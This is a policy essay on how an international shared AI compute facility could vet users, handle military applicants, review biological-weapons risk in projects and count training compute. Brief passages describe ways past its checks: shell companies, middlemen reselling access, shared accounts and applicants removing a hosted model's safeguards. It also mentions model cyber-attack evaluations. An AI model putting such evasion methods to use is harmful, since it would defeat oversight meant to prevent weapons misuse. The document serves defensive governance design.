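AI developers have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since they want to give biologists and security researchers help that they deny to the public. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models through its API. Somebody at the organisation had to present a government ID from a country that OpenAI supports, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 the company added Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individual security researchers verify their identity and businesses request access for a whole team. When Anthropic added filters against biological weapons work to one of its models in May 2025, it allowed for exemptions for vetted customers with a legitimate need.

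The 90-day rule is an easy way to stop one person from opening many accounts, and a facility could adopt it immediately. Whole-team access is riskier because the developer relies on the employer to know its staff. Requiring an ID from a supported country excludes some honest applicants before anyone has reviewed their work.

A user wrongly blocked by one company can try a competitor, but under a global limit, a researcher refused by the facility may have nowhere else to go. The facility should therefore publish, by country, how long applicants wait in each risk tier and how many refusals it later reverses.

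### When a state applies, or vouches for someone

A company checks customers against its own government's lists of restricted parties, but a facility that belongs to many governments has no default list. If it adopted the American lists, China would be helping to pay for a facility that rejected Chinese universities because the US had listed them. Adopting Chinese lists would create the same problem for the US. The UN Security Council's sanctions lists bind all UN members, but they are short, and any permanent member can keep an ally off them.

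A workable compromise might be to refuse anyone on a UN list. If an applicant is on a member's national list, the facility would ask that government for its evidence and then make its own decision. Some governments will not share intelligence with an international body that includes their rivals, so in those cases the facility would have to rely on what it can find itself.

Egan and Heim propose a body for compute similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989. The Task Force sets common standards against money laundering and names countries that fail to apply them. A compute body could assess how carefully a state checks its own researchers, which is easier for rival states to agree on than whether the state is friendly.

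States could also sponsor applicants. A ministry would confirm that a researcher exists and works at a certain institute, and the state would lose part of its allocation if she misused the machines. This penalty would give the ministry a reason to check applicants before vouching for them. Sponsorship still cannot establish what the work is for, because a government that wanted weapons calculations would vouch for its own weapons scientists.

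If applicants needed their own government's sponsorship, every government could veto applications from its citizens, including those who had fled. An Iranian physicist with asylum in Norway, for example, cannot ask the Iranian government for a letter, and if the facility wrote to that government to confirm her degree, it might reveal where she lives. Her Norwegian university or the Norwegian government can vouch for her instead. Stateless scholars have no passport, but many countries issue travel documents to stateless people and refugees who live there, and the facility could accept these as proof of identity.

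Most nationals of sanctioned states should pass the same check as anyone else. Where a person lives and works is a better guide than citizenship, because it determines which government can demand the results. A US defence law of December 2025 uses a similar test, barring people based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the Pentagon's cloud systems, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. ProPublica had earlier revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain those systems. Part of the concern was that Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data.

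The test has gaps, since a government can threaten the family of a researcher who lives abroad. The facility can limit the damage by keeping her model's weights on site, which leaves her less to hand over. Supervised access is weaker protection than it sounds. Microsoft had American "digital escorts" watch its engineers in China, and ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the expertise to follow the engineers' work.

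### A start-up with a foreign shareholder

Suppose a drug-discovery start-up in Lisbon asks for 100 chips for three months. Its founders own 61%, a Portuguese fund 12%, a Singapore fund 18% and a Hong Kong company 9%. After further research, staff learn that a Chinese state-owned investment company owns 60% of the Singapore fund and all of the Hong Kong company.

Whether this investor passes the 25% mark depends on how staff calculate its stake. If they multiply the shares along each chain, it owns 0.6 × 18% + 9% = 19.8%, which is below the mark. If they treat a majority owner as controlling the whole fund, the investor controls 18% + 9% = 27%, which is above it. The facility has to choose one method and publish it. Counting control seems safer, because a chain of majority stakes is a cheap way to buy influence. The definition also refers to individuals, and no individual owns a quarter of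 a state company, so staff who follow the text literally may find no owner.

The start-up has its headquarters in Lisbon and no parent company in China, so the new American rule would probably not require a licence on its account. Its shareholders would still need checking. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) advises that suppliers and data centres must check customers for any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries.

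Staff should next read the shareholders' agreement. If the agreement gives the investor dividends and a vote at the annual meeting, the facility could approve the project on condition that the company reports any sale of shares in advance and that nobody from the investor gets an account. If it gives the investor copies of technical work, or a veto over who else may license it, staff should vet the investor as if it were also an applicant. If the founders refuse to show the agreement, the application should wait until they do.

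If China is a member of the pool, its state investor could apply openly, and the ownership would matter less than the reason for splitting it between two companies. The split may have an innocent tax explanation, and staff should ask for it.

### How the check fails

Shell companies are an old way round a KYC check. Egan and Heim hoped that an American requirement for companies to disclose their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shells harder to use. According to Encompass, a vendor of customer-checking software, the Treasury has since permanently exempted American companies and will delete the data that Americans had already filed. Staff trying to find out who owns an American company will therefore often have to rely on what the company tells them. The usual signs of a shell are that it is younger than the project it proposes, shares its address with hundreds of other companies,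 and has its bills paid by somebody else.

A middleman can get past the check without false papers. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. If they are right, a check on Megaspeed alone could have found nothing wrong. The warning sign is a customer that buys far more compute than its own business could use and will not name its users.

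Shared accounts leave traces in the logs, such as activity from two cities in the same hour or around the clock. Some of these patterns are harmless, since a technician may submit jobs for five colleagues, and a VPN can make a user in Nairobi appear to be in Frankfurt. Giving each user a physical security key would prevent most casual sharing, but users could still lend the key along with the account.

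The last failure, using nationality as a stand-in for risk, is harder to see because each decision looks prudent on its own. One sign is that reviewers reject applicants from one country, approve applicants from another with similar projects and employers, and can give no reason except nationality. The facility can test for this by giving two groups of reviewers the same application with different nationalities on it. It should also check the nationalities of people it catches misusing the machines. If most come from countries whose applicants are readily approved, the practice is turning away good researchers and adding little security.

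## Military and intelligence users

A defence ministry would easily pass an identity check, because nobody doubts who it is or who controls it. The members of a pool, some of them rivals, would still have to decide whether machines they pay for together should serve armed forces and intelligence agencies at all. KAUST bans military work, but it is a single university operating under another country's export licence. A pool's members would have to choose their own rule, and there are three serious candidates.

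### Exclusion, civil work or an enclave

The facility could refuse armed forces, intelligence agencies and anyone working on their behalf. Supporters of this rule would argue that no parliament should have to fund computers on which a rival designs weapons. They would add that a flat ban spares staff from guessing at users' motives and lets scientists work beside colleagues from hostile countries without anyone suspecting them of helping an army.

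Alternatively, the facility could admit military and intelligence bodies for declared civil work. Supporters of this option note that armed forces routinely treat patients, search for lost ships and clear up after floods. Italy's air force long provided the country's public weather forecast, so a ban on military bodies would have penalised Italian farmers who relied on it. On this view, reviewers should judge the project and disregard the applicant's military status.

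The last option is an enclave, a part of the facility with its own chips, network and security-cleared staff, closed to civil users. Its supporters think armed forces will use AI whatever the facility decides, and they would rather that work ran on machines whose size and electricity use inspectors can measure. They also doubt that military and intelligence users would describe secret projects honestly, and an enclave would require these users only to stay within the limit on training.

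### CERN's clause

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the best-known ban on military work. Its twelve founding states included neutral Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia alongside NATO members such as France and Britain. Article II of the convention they signed in 1953 requires the laboratory to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available.

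The clause restricts only the work, so a physicist whose home institute has army contracts can still join an experiment. Much of the enforcement comes from publication, since an army gains little advantage over its rivals from results they can also read.

A compute facility could copy the ban but only part of the publication rule, because it would hold patient records, company models and some findings too dangerous to release. The clause's long survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because few armies want a particle collider, while any of them could use 500 AI chips.

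### EuroHPC's rules before and after January 2026

EuroHPC JU has moved away from requiring a civilian focus. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) required use of its machines to "focus on civilian applications", and the preamble counted cybersecurity work with possible dual uses among them. However, the rules already gave armed forces a way to gain access. If the EU requested direct access in a case it considered essential for its security and defence, EuroHPC JU's executive director had to grant it. The same article covers health emergencies and other crises.

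The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) left the emergency route in place but removed the civilian focus from the article on who may use the machines. The removed wording came closest to excluding armed forces, but no clause admits them by name. For the planned AI gigafactories, the regulation requires EuroHPC JU's Governing Board to write specific access rules for projects "related to security". It does not define security, which could mean a hospital's defences against hackers, a border agency or an army.

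Those specific rules will govern only the EU's share of a gigafactory's time. The EU may cover up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and its access time is proportional to what it pays. A defence firm that bought time commercially from the operator would apparently not be subject to these rules, but the tender's requirement of extra security measures for dual-use work would still apply.

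The EU holds half the votes on the conditions for using its computing time, and its member states hold the rest. Norway and Türkiye belong to EuroHPC JU, and their scientists can qualify for that time, but neither state would have a vote on which security projects could run alongside their work.

The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) lists defence among the sectors that need large amounts of compute, and it has no special rule for security projects. The Council, which only had to consult Parliament, adopted its own text as the final law and omitted defence from that passage. All delegations were in favour, including those of militarily neutral states such as Austria and Ireland, according to the Council of the EU's notice closing the vote, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026).

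### The EU's turn towards defence

A month earlier, the EU had been much more open about its military aims. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) states that gigafactories "should become key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the power of AI in defence technologies. A preamble creates no right of access, but the binding articles also support defence uses. The Digital Europe Programme, which helps fund EuroHPC JU's machines, now has the general aim of supporting dual-use projects. Defence has also joined health and education among the areas of public interest that the programme helps to use supercomputers and AI.

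Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has changed less. Its research must still focus exclusively on civil applications, except under one scheme that funds young companies. That scheme may now support products with potential dual uses and, when investing in companies that are scaling up, critical defence technologies. Horizon Europe may supply up to €1.66 billion of the €4.12 billion the EU has set aside for EuroHPC JU. Two research groups on the same machine could therefore work under different rules if different programmes fund them.

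The EU has admitted more military work while expanding its powers to exclude outsiders from it. For dual-use projects under the Digital Europe Programme, it may now exclude organisations from partner countries, as well as EU companies controlled from abroad, if it has a justified security reason. It can extend the exclusion to the use of what the project builds, so access to the machines would depend on ownership checks. The restrictions must be proportionate and strictly necessary.

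A worldwide pool that admitted military work would face the same pressure to shut some members out of part of the facility, even though they would still be paying for it.

### Four applicants who don't fit

Suppose an air force runs its country's weather office and asks to use the facility to forecast storms. Officials could use the forecast to warn fishermen, and pilots could use it to time a raid, so no reviewer can separate the civil use from the military one. The facility can require the office to publish the forecast when the air force receives it, which gives rivals the same information. A request for a secret, very detailed forecast of wind across a border, which would help predict where a cloud of gas would drift, does not meet this requirement.

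A defence ministry's hospital might want to adapt a language model for its doctors, as the medical university did. A ban on military organisations would exclude it, although many of its patients may be veterans and soldiers' families. The Geneva Conventions protect military hospitals as long as nobody uses them to harm the enemy, so states have experience of treating military medicine separately. The facility could adopt that distinction and admit the hospital on the same terms as a civilian one. Both kinds of hospital would still need an expert review for a study of how nerve agents affect the body.

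The third case is a university with defence contracts. Excluding every such university would shut out many of the world's best engineering schools, so staff should assess the project instead. They need to know who funds it, who receives the results first and whether a sponsor can stop publication. If a defence ministry can stop publication, the facility should treat the ministry as the real applicant.

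A civil project can help an army indirectly even when its application is truthful. Suppose a university owns 200 chips and uses half for medicine and half for defence contracts. If it moves the medical work to the shared facility, it can double the number of chips it uses for defence. Reading the project plan more carefully would not prevent this.

Finally, a national AI security institute might ask to test models' cyber-attack skills by measuring how far they could break into a mock company network. A hacker preparing an attack would do much the same thing, and the institute may share staff or findings with an intelligence agency. A strict ban would exclude the institute, which would be perverse under a global limit on training, because members need to know what existing models can do.

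The difference is whether the institute leaves with test scores, which are useful to everybody, or with working methods of breaking into real software, which can be used in attacks until somebody fixes the flaws. The facility could let the institute run its tests on an isolated network if the institute reports new flaws to the software's makers and shares its scores with every member. Inviting testers from several states to work together would be better still, although some governments would refuse to show their methods.

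An intelligence agency's other projects rarely allow this kind of solution. If an agency asks for a translation model, it can't let staff check whether the model will translate foreign newspapers or intercepted phone calls. The civil-work rule depends on checking, so the facility should refuse the request. An agency's public cyber-defence branch can be an exception if it accepts the same conditions as the security institute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and helps protect hospitals.

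### Would a ban push military work out of sight?

Admitting armies to the facility would mostly reveal work they don't mind showing, because a general staff with its own computer would hardly run a secret weapons project where foreigners keep the logs. Opponents of a ban on military users argue that armies refused by the facility will use national machines that nobody inspects. The US Energy Department relied on similar reasoning in 1994, when it preferred a shared computer for Israel's universities to smaller ones in separate buildings, but it was concerned about scientists who might misuse a civilian machine.

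If the treaty lets inspectors visit every large national cluster, including military ones, banning military users from the shared facility cannot hide a large training run from them. If the treaty exempts military clusters, the sensitive work is already hidden, and admitting military users to the shared facility would bring little of it into view. Concern about hidden work is therefore a better reason to inspect national clusters than to admit military users to the shared facility.

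The objection to a ban on military use is stronger for a small state that owns no cluster and has promised not to build one. Its army would get no compute from the shared facility, while a stronger neighbour's army kept its own machines. Some states might refuse to sign because of this inequality. Letting armies use the facility for civil work and to defend their networks would reduce the grievance but not remove it.

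Supporters of a ban reply that admitting military users lends shared resources to a rival's arms programme. The example of the university with 200 chips shows that a ban would not fully prevent this, since any state can move civil work to the pool and free its own machines for the army. But a state cannot free more chips than it already owns. Suppose a state has 300 chips at home and a right to 5% of a 75,000-chip site. Under a ban, its army can gain at most 300 chips. With direct access it could use 3,750, linked closely enough to train a model that the machines at home could not handle in a reasonable time. For a pool that includes rivals, I find this difference the strongest reason to keep military work out.

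An enclave would give armies that direct access, but it would endanger the rest of the site. Under the laws of war, a building that makes an effective contribution to military action can become a lawful target, although an attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians. That building could be running a hospital's model alongside an army's targeting software. Rivals would hesitate to put their secrets on another state's territory, so an enclave would probably attract only the host's allies.

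The most defensible rule for a worldwide pool is close to CERN's. It would ban work for military requirements, no matter who applies, but admit military bodies for civil work that staff can check. The isolated network for testing AI models would be the only closed area. An alliance building its own pool could reasonably choose a different rule.

### A military exemption from the training limit

Governments often exempt their armed forces from rules on technology. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the standard inspection agreement for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarines.

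A similar exemption would do more damage to a limit on AI training, because a large general-purpose model has no distinctively military form. A government could call any run military and later use the finished model in its civil service or hand it to a national company. The amount of hardware needed is modest. If a treaty exempted 10,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform

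10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second.

A 75,000-chip site could use less than a seventh of its chips and still reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days. That is the rough outside estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

With the exemption in place, other states would also learn very little from clean inspections of a government's civilian clusters, because a government that meant to break the limit would do so in the exempt building. Those states would have good reason to claim the exemption too, even if nobody had cheated.

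States could instead let armed forces keep the purpose and content of their work secret while holding them to the same limit on workload size. Inspectors would count chips and measure how much computing each cluster had done without reading the data. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because its challenge inspections can include military sites, where the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so its procedure for protecting secrets was not tested in response to a real accusation during that time.

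## Reviewing projects for weapons risk

A ban on military work doesn't settle how to handle a civilian project whose results would help someone make a weapon, such as the medical university's model for predicting which compounds are poisonous. A limit on the size of training runs doesn't either, because some of the models that matter most for biological weapons are far smaller than frontier models.

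### Small models of dangerous things

A biological sequence model learns from proteins or genomes in much the same way as a language model learns from text. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* describes experiments with more than 300 such models. The largest had 10.7 billion weights, and the longest runs used 200 billion tokens, the small pieces into which developers cut their data. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight per token, so even the largest model on the most data would have needed only about

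6 × 10.7 × 10⁹ × 200 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

That is roughly 1/1,500 of the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The university's 500 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, could do the job in 18 hours. This is about 9,000 chip-hours, well below the 50,000 that EuroHPC JU allows companies after a four-day check.

Some protein models are much larger. Training xTrimoPGLM-100B, published in 2023, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, based on the comparison in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which is still only 3% of the GPT-4 estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, also finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

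The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) tried to deal with this by setting a second, lower threshold. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10²³. Until President Trump revoked the order, the lower threshold covered xTrimoPGLM-100B but none of the 300 smaller models, and size is a poor guide to which of them is more worrying. Epoch AI singles out models that predict a pathogen's properties, such as how easily a virus spreads, as having dual-use potential. A small model of that kind deserves more attention than a huge model of harmless enzymes.

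A compute limit low enough to stop such a model would have to be below 10²² FLOP, about a hundredth of what the university wants for its doctors, and would block much of the facility's legitimate work. The facility therefore needs people to read the proposals instead. These reviewers should expect to approve most of them, because someone with a model's prediction would still have to make the agent and test it to have a weapon.

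### How biologists review hazardous research

Biologists have the most experience with this kind of review. They use the term "dual-use research of concern" for legitimate research whose results could readily be used to cause serious harm. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, trace the idea to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council.

From 2012, US agencies that fund research checked their own projects. In 2014 the government also required scientists to tell their university if a project showed warning signs. The university had to evaluate the project and notify the government if it agreed, or risk losing federal money. According to Medical Xpress (2014), officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on 15 listed pathogens, and only a handful met the criteria for special attention. A narrow list evidently keeps the number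 of referrals small, but it misses dangerous work on anything not listed.

The case that tested this system began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu to pass between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had similar results. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, though it did not spread between humans. Both teams had American funding, and both had sent papers to leading journals.

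US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on such research, to look at the papers. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. Under the plan described in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, authorised researchers would still have received the full version. The board had no legal power over the journals, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

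NSABB changed its mind less than four months later. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further review. In a statement quoted by MDedge, the board said new information had changed its calculation of risks and benefits. By then, Fouchier had told an open meeting that his virus was less transmissible and less deadly than early press reports suggested. The World Health Organization (WHO) had also advised full publication a month before the vote, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

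The board reversed its position partly because its experts had learned more and partly because it had no lawful way to release the work to a limited group. CTV News reported that American export-control law would have made it impossible to share the withheld details with the researchers who needed them. One board member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to stick with redaction.

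The board also came in too late, after the experiments were over, when it could affect only what the journals printed. A compute facility can review a project before it starts, and it should prepare its arrangements for limited release before it needs them.

### The American rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House merged its rules on dual-use research with those on enhancing pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's policy, gave the new rules an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about risky projects, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

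Universities had prepared for the rules to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 120 days. He also ordered agencies to pause or end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. On 18 June the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, gave institutions until the end of the month to search their portfolios, according to Elliott (2025).

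The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It works as follows:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project might make a biological agent more dangerous.
2. If it might, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution write a first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If the funding agency is interested, they add a full assessment and a risk-mitigation plan, which sets out changes to the experiment and safeguards such as tighter cybersecurity.
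4. A single government-wide panel advises the agency, with a target of 90 days, and the agency decides.
5. The institution's committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work turns into banned research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours.

The panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and an institution can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding for a false answer.

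The new policy drops the list of pathogens and covers any biological agent. It bans funding for research that could cause serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. The panel therefore has to decide whether a borderline project falls under the ban, and the mitigation plan has to change the experiment so that the ban doesn't apply.

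The most important provision for a compute facility is the policy's exemption for purely computational research. The policy does not prohibit such research, even software for designing new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that a White House group will monitor AI in biology instead. The exemption makes some sense for a laboratory funder, because the policy applies again as soon as someone proposes to make what the software designed. The facility hosts only computation, so it has no later chance to review the project.

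### The smallpox committee

The oversight of smallpox research is the closest international precedent for judging individual projects. WHO authorises only two laboratories to hold the live virus, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes the oversight committee, which WHO convened in 1999 with members from all its regions. The committee oversees all research on the live virus and the safety inspections of both laboratories, and reports every year to the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet.

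A scientific subcommittee approves the proposals. The work can be routine. According to WHO, all the live-virus projects it had approved for 2013–14 were extensions of existing ones. A harder case came in 2004, when the committee voted to let researchers genetically engineer the virus for the first time. The researchers wanted to insert a fluorescent marker that would speed up the search for drugs, according to Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?*. WHO sent the recommendation and members' views to its biosafety advisers, and then to another committee for a final ruling (WHO, 2004).

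For about a quarter of a century, the United States and Russia have thus let an international panel look at individual experiments on one of the most dangerous viruses known. This is encouraging, but the committee handles one virus and two laboratories, both of which belong to powerful states that could ignore it. A compute facility would receive thousands of applications from many countries. It would also own the machines and could decline to run a job, a power that WHO lacks.

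### From declaration to renewal

The review would begin with the application form, which should ask about data and outputs because asking applicants whether they mean harm is pointless. It could ask whether the training data include pathogen genomes or toxicity measurements, whether the finished model could help someone make a harmful agent more effective, and whether the project involves nuclear or explosives calculations. It should also ask whether applicants plan to remove a hosted model's safeguards. The medical university would answer yes to the question about toxicity.

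Staff with scientific training would then compare the answers with the project plan and decide whether to refer it. The triggers for referral have to be narrow. Tools for designing new proteins, drugs or genetic sequences make up more than half of Epoch AI's database of biological models, so a rule that referred anything that "designs molecules" would send most drug research to the board. Staff should also select a random sample of the "no" answers for a full reading, as the American panel may do.

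Inference needs a different approach, since nobody could review every question that users put to a model. The board could review each hosted model once and decide which users may use which capabilities.

Each referred file would go to three reviewers. One should know the hazard, another should know AI, and the third could come from a neighbouring field to question the assumptions of the other two. They would write their assessments separately before comparing them, because the first opinion voiced tends to sway the others. Three reviewers will certainly disagree at times, since six of the 18 NSABB members voted against the majority on Fouchier's paper even after weeks of argument. If the reviewers disagree on whether to refuse a project, the file should go to a larger panel, much as WHO referred its smallpox dispute to a higher body.

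The board can often approve a project with conditions. It might tell the university to leave the most lethal compounds out of its training data and keep the model on the facility's machines. Drug developers could submit a compound and learn only whether it is too toxic to pursue, without seeing a ranking of the most toxic compounds. These conditions make the model less useful for research, because scientists can't fully explore why a compound is dangerous, but they keep most of the benefit to patients.

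An annual check would come too late for a project that lasts two months. The facility should require new approval for every new allocation, and whenever the team changes its data, aims or members. Researchers can't always predict what a model will be able to do, so the board should also test the finished model for the hazard under review before anyone takes the weights out of the facility.

### Who sits on the board

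The American panel must include experts in microbiology, clinical medicine, biosecurity, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, among other fields. The policy doesn't name AI, though the panel may add subjects. A facility's board would need AI specialists from the start, along with people who understand chemical and nuclear weapons. The smallpox committee's practice of drawing members from every region is worth copying, and so is the composition of the NSABB. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting experts and 15 non-voting federal agencies and departments. Member governments could likewise share what they know with the board without voting on cases.

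Conflicts of interest would be more complicated than in a national system, because a reviewer's government might want the project to fail. Reviewers should be disqualified from a file if they work at the applicant's university, compete with the applicant's research group, or advise a company that sells a rival product. Nationality can't be a general bar, since almost any reviewer comes from a state that has rivals. A sensible rule would be that no two reviewers of a file come from the same state, and none from the applicant's. The facility should publish the names of all board members but not who reviewed which file, so that governments don't know whom to pressure.

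Weapons experts also tend to have ties to defence organisations. WHO lists a scientist from a British defence laboratory as chair of the smallpox committee. Excluding everyone with such a background would leave few people able to recognise a weapon, so disclosure and a mixed panel are better protection against conflicts of interest than a ban.

Over the years, the board's files would accumulate dangerous ideas that nobody has yet tried. Reviewers should read the files on the facility's own machines, without making copies, and see only the parts they need. Public reports can give the number of projects referred, refused and approved in each field without describing the projects. Refusal letters are harder to write, because a precise explanation of why a project is dangerous can teach someone how to do harm, while a vague one makes an appeal difficult.

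The export-control problem of 2012 could return here. If an American applicant's file contains export-controlled technical data, showing it to a reviewer from another country may count as an export. The states that supply the facility would have to agree on an exemption for the board before the facility opened, or some reviewers could not legally read the most sensitive files.

### How many reviewers it would take

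Suppose the facility receives 2,000 applications a quarter and staff refer 5% of them. If three reviewers spend six hours on each file, the board needs

2,000 × 0.05 × 3 × 6 = 1,800 reviewer-hours.

Reviewing the projects would take about 1,800 hours a quarter, or four full-time reviewers working about 450 hours each. The facility would want to divide this work among many part-time experts, because a virologist can't judge a project involving nerve agents. Thirty experts would each work about 60 hours a quarter, or less than five hours a week.

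The first reading, at 20 minutes per application, adds about 670 hours. If one reviewer also spends two hours on each of 190 files sampled from the 1,900 that staff did not refer, that adds another 380. The total is then about 2,850 hours a quarter, which would cost €570,000 at €200 an hour, a tiny fraction of the billions that a gigafactory costs.

The referral rate matters far more than the hourly fee. If vague rules led cautious staff to refer 20% of applications, reading alone would take the panel 7,200 hours, the work of 16 full-time reviewers. The six-hour reading time is also a guess. It should be enough for a short proposal to adapt an existing model, but the NSABB spent months reviewing two papers.

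### What critics say about project review

The most common complaint is that nobody can tell in advance what the rules cover. Imperiale and Casadevall argued in 2015 that the concept of dual use had failed to identify which research needed scrutiny. The 2026 policy has revived the argument. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, thinks the policy's effects could range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

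There is evidence that restrictions on high-risk research have also held up work that appears less dangerous. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects the US government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials had also stopped some work on antibodies that had no direct link to a pathogen.

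Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, defends the policy's case-by-case treatment of grey areas because no list can cover everything the life sciences will come up with. He is right that lists go out of date, but case-by-case treatment doesn't help a scientist who has to decide what to propose next month. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends defined, objective criteria that both human experts and AI systems could apply. A facility could publish such criteria with anonymised examples of past decisions, and offer a quick ruling on a one-page outline before anyone writes a full application.

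Review also has a reputation for being slow. The NSABB proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research in June 2007 and was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* Governments caused that delay and the late replacement of the 2024 policy, so neither shows that expert reading is slow. Still, even the American panel's 90-day target is longer than the university's whole project. The facility could promise a decision on referred files within, say, 15 working days. If the board misses the date, the file should go to its chair, who must decide or explain the delay to the applicant. Approving late files automatically would reward applicants who swamp the reviewers, and refusing them automatically would give the board no reason to hurry.

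Another objection is that scientists and universities police themselves, although they gain money and prestige from the work. The government argued in 2014 that scientists know their own research best and will notice new risks first. That is true, but the same knowledge lets them hide a risk more easily than anyone else. Under the older rules, work could escape review if no federal money paid for it. Boston University officials said this applied to one of their contested studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A compute facility could review every project that needs its machines, whoever funds it. Random audits would catch some false declarations, and losing access would be a serious penalty if a treaty left few other places to go. Applicants could still run small models elsewhere, since a 9,000 chip-hour job needs only eight chips for about seven weeks. This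 is probably the most serious limit on what any review at the facility can achieve for biological models.

Few people understand both AI and weapons, and this shortage can't be fixed quickly. Pairing a specialist in each works when the danger lies clearly in one field, but a virologist may not realise that a model can generalise beyond its training data, and an AI researcher may not recognise which generalisations matter. The facility could train reviewers by having them work through old cases together, and borrow experts from national AI security institutes and defence laboratories. Until it has enough qualified reviewers, it should limit how many high-risk projects it takes on each quarter, and tell applicants that this is why they are waiting.

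## Setting a compute ceiling for each run

After the review board approves a project, the facility must decide how much compute the project may use. Staff can't decide this from the proposal alone, because a plan to adapt a medical model and a plan to build a rival to the best commercial systems may describe similar data and methods. The facility therefore needs a per-run ceiling, which is the most compute that one approved training job may use, and a method of counting compute that both applicants and staff accept.

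### Two ways to count

Staff can estimate the size of a training run from the model or from the machines. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help developers work out which EU rules apply to them, give a formula for each. For an ordinary language model, the token formula is the rule of thumb already applied to protein models:

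training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and staff count a token again each time the model rereads it. For every token, the model does about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and working out how to correct each weight afterwards takes about four more. Suppose the medical university fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 1 billion tokens of clinical text:

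6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The 500 chips it asked for could do this in about 35 minutes. For comparison, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The chip formula is the sum that sized the university's request, chips × peak speed × seconds, multiplied by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. A month on 1,024 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, at 40% utilisation, gives

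1,024 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

The two formulas should roughly agree. Meta reported about 31 million H100 chip-hours for its 405-billion-weight model. At full speed those chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the token formula implies that they ran at about a third of their peak, which is normal.

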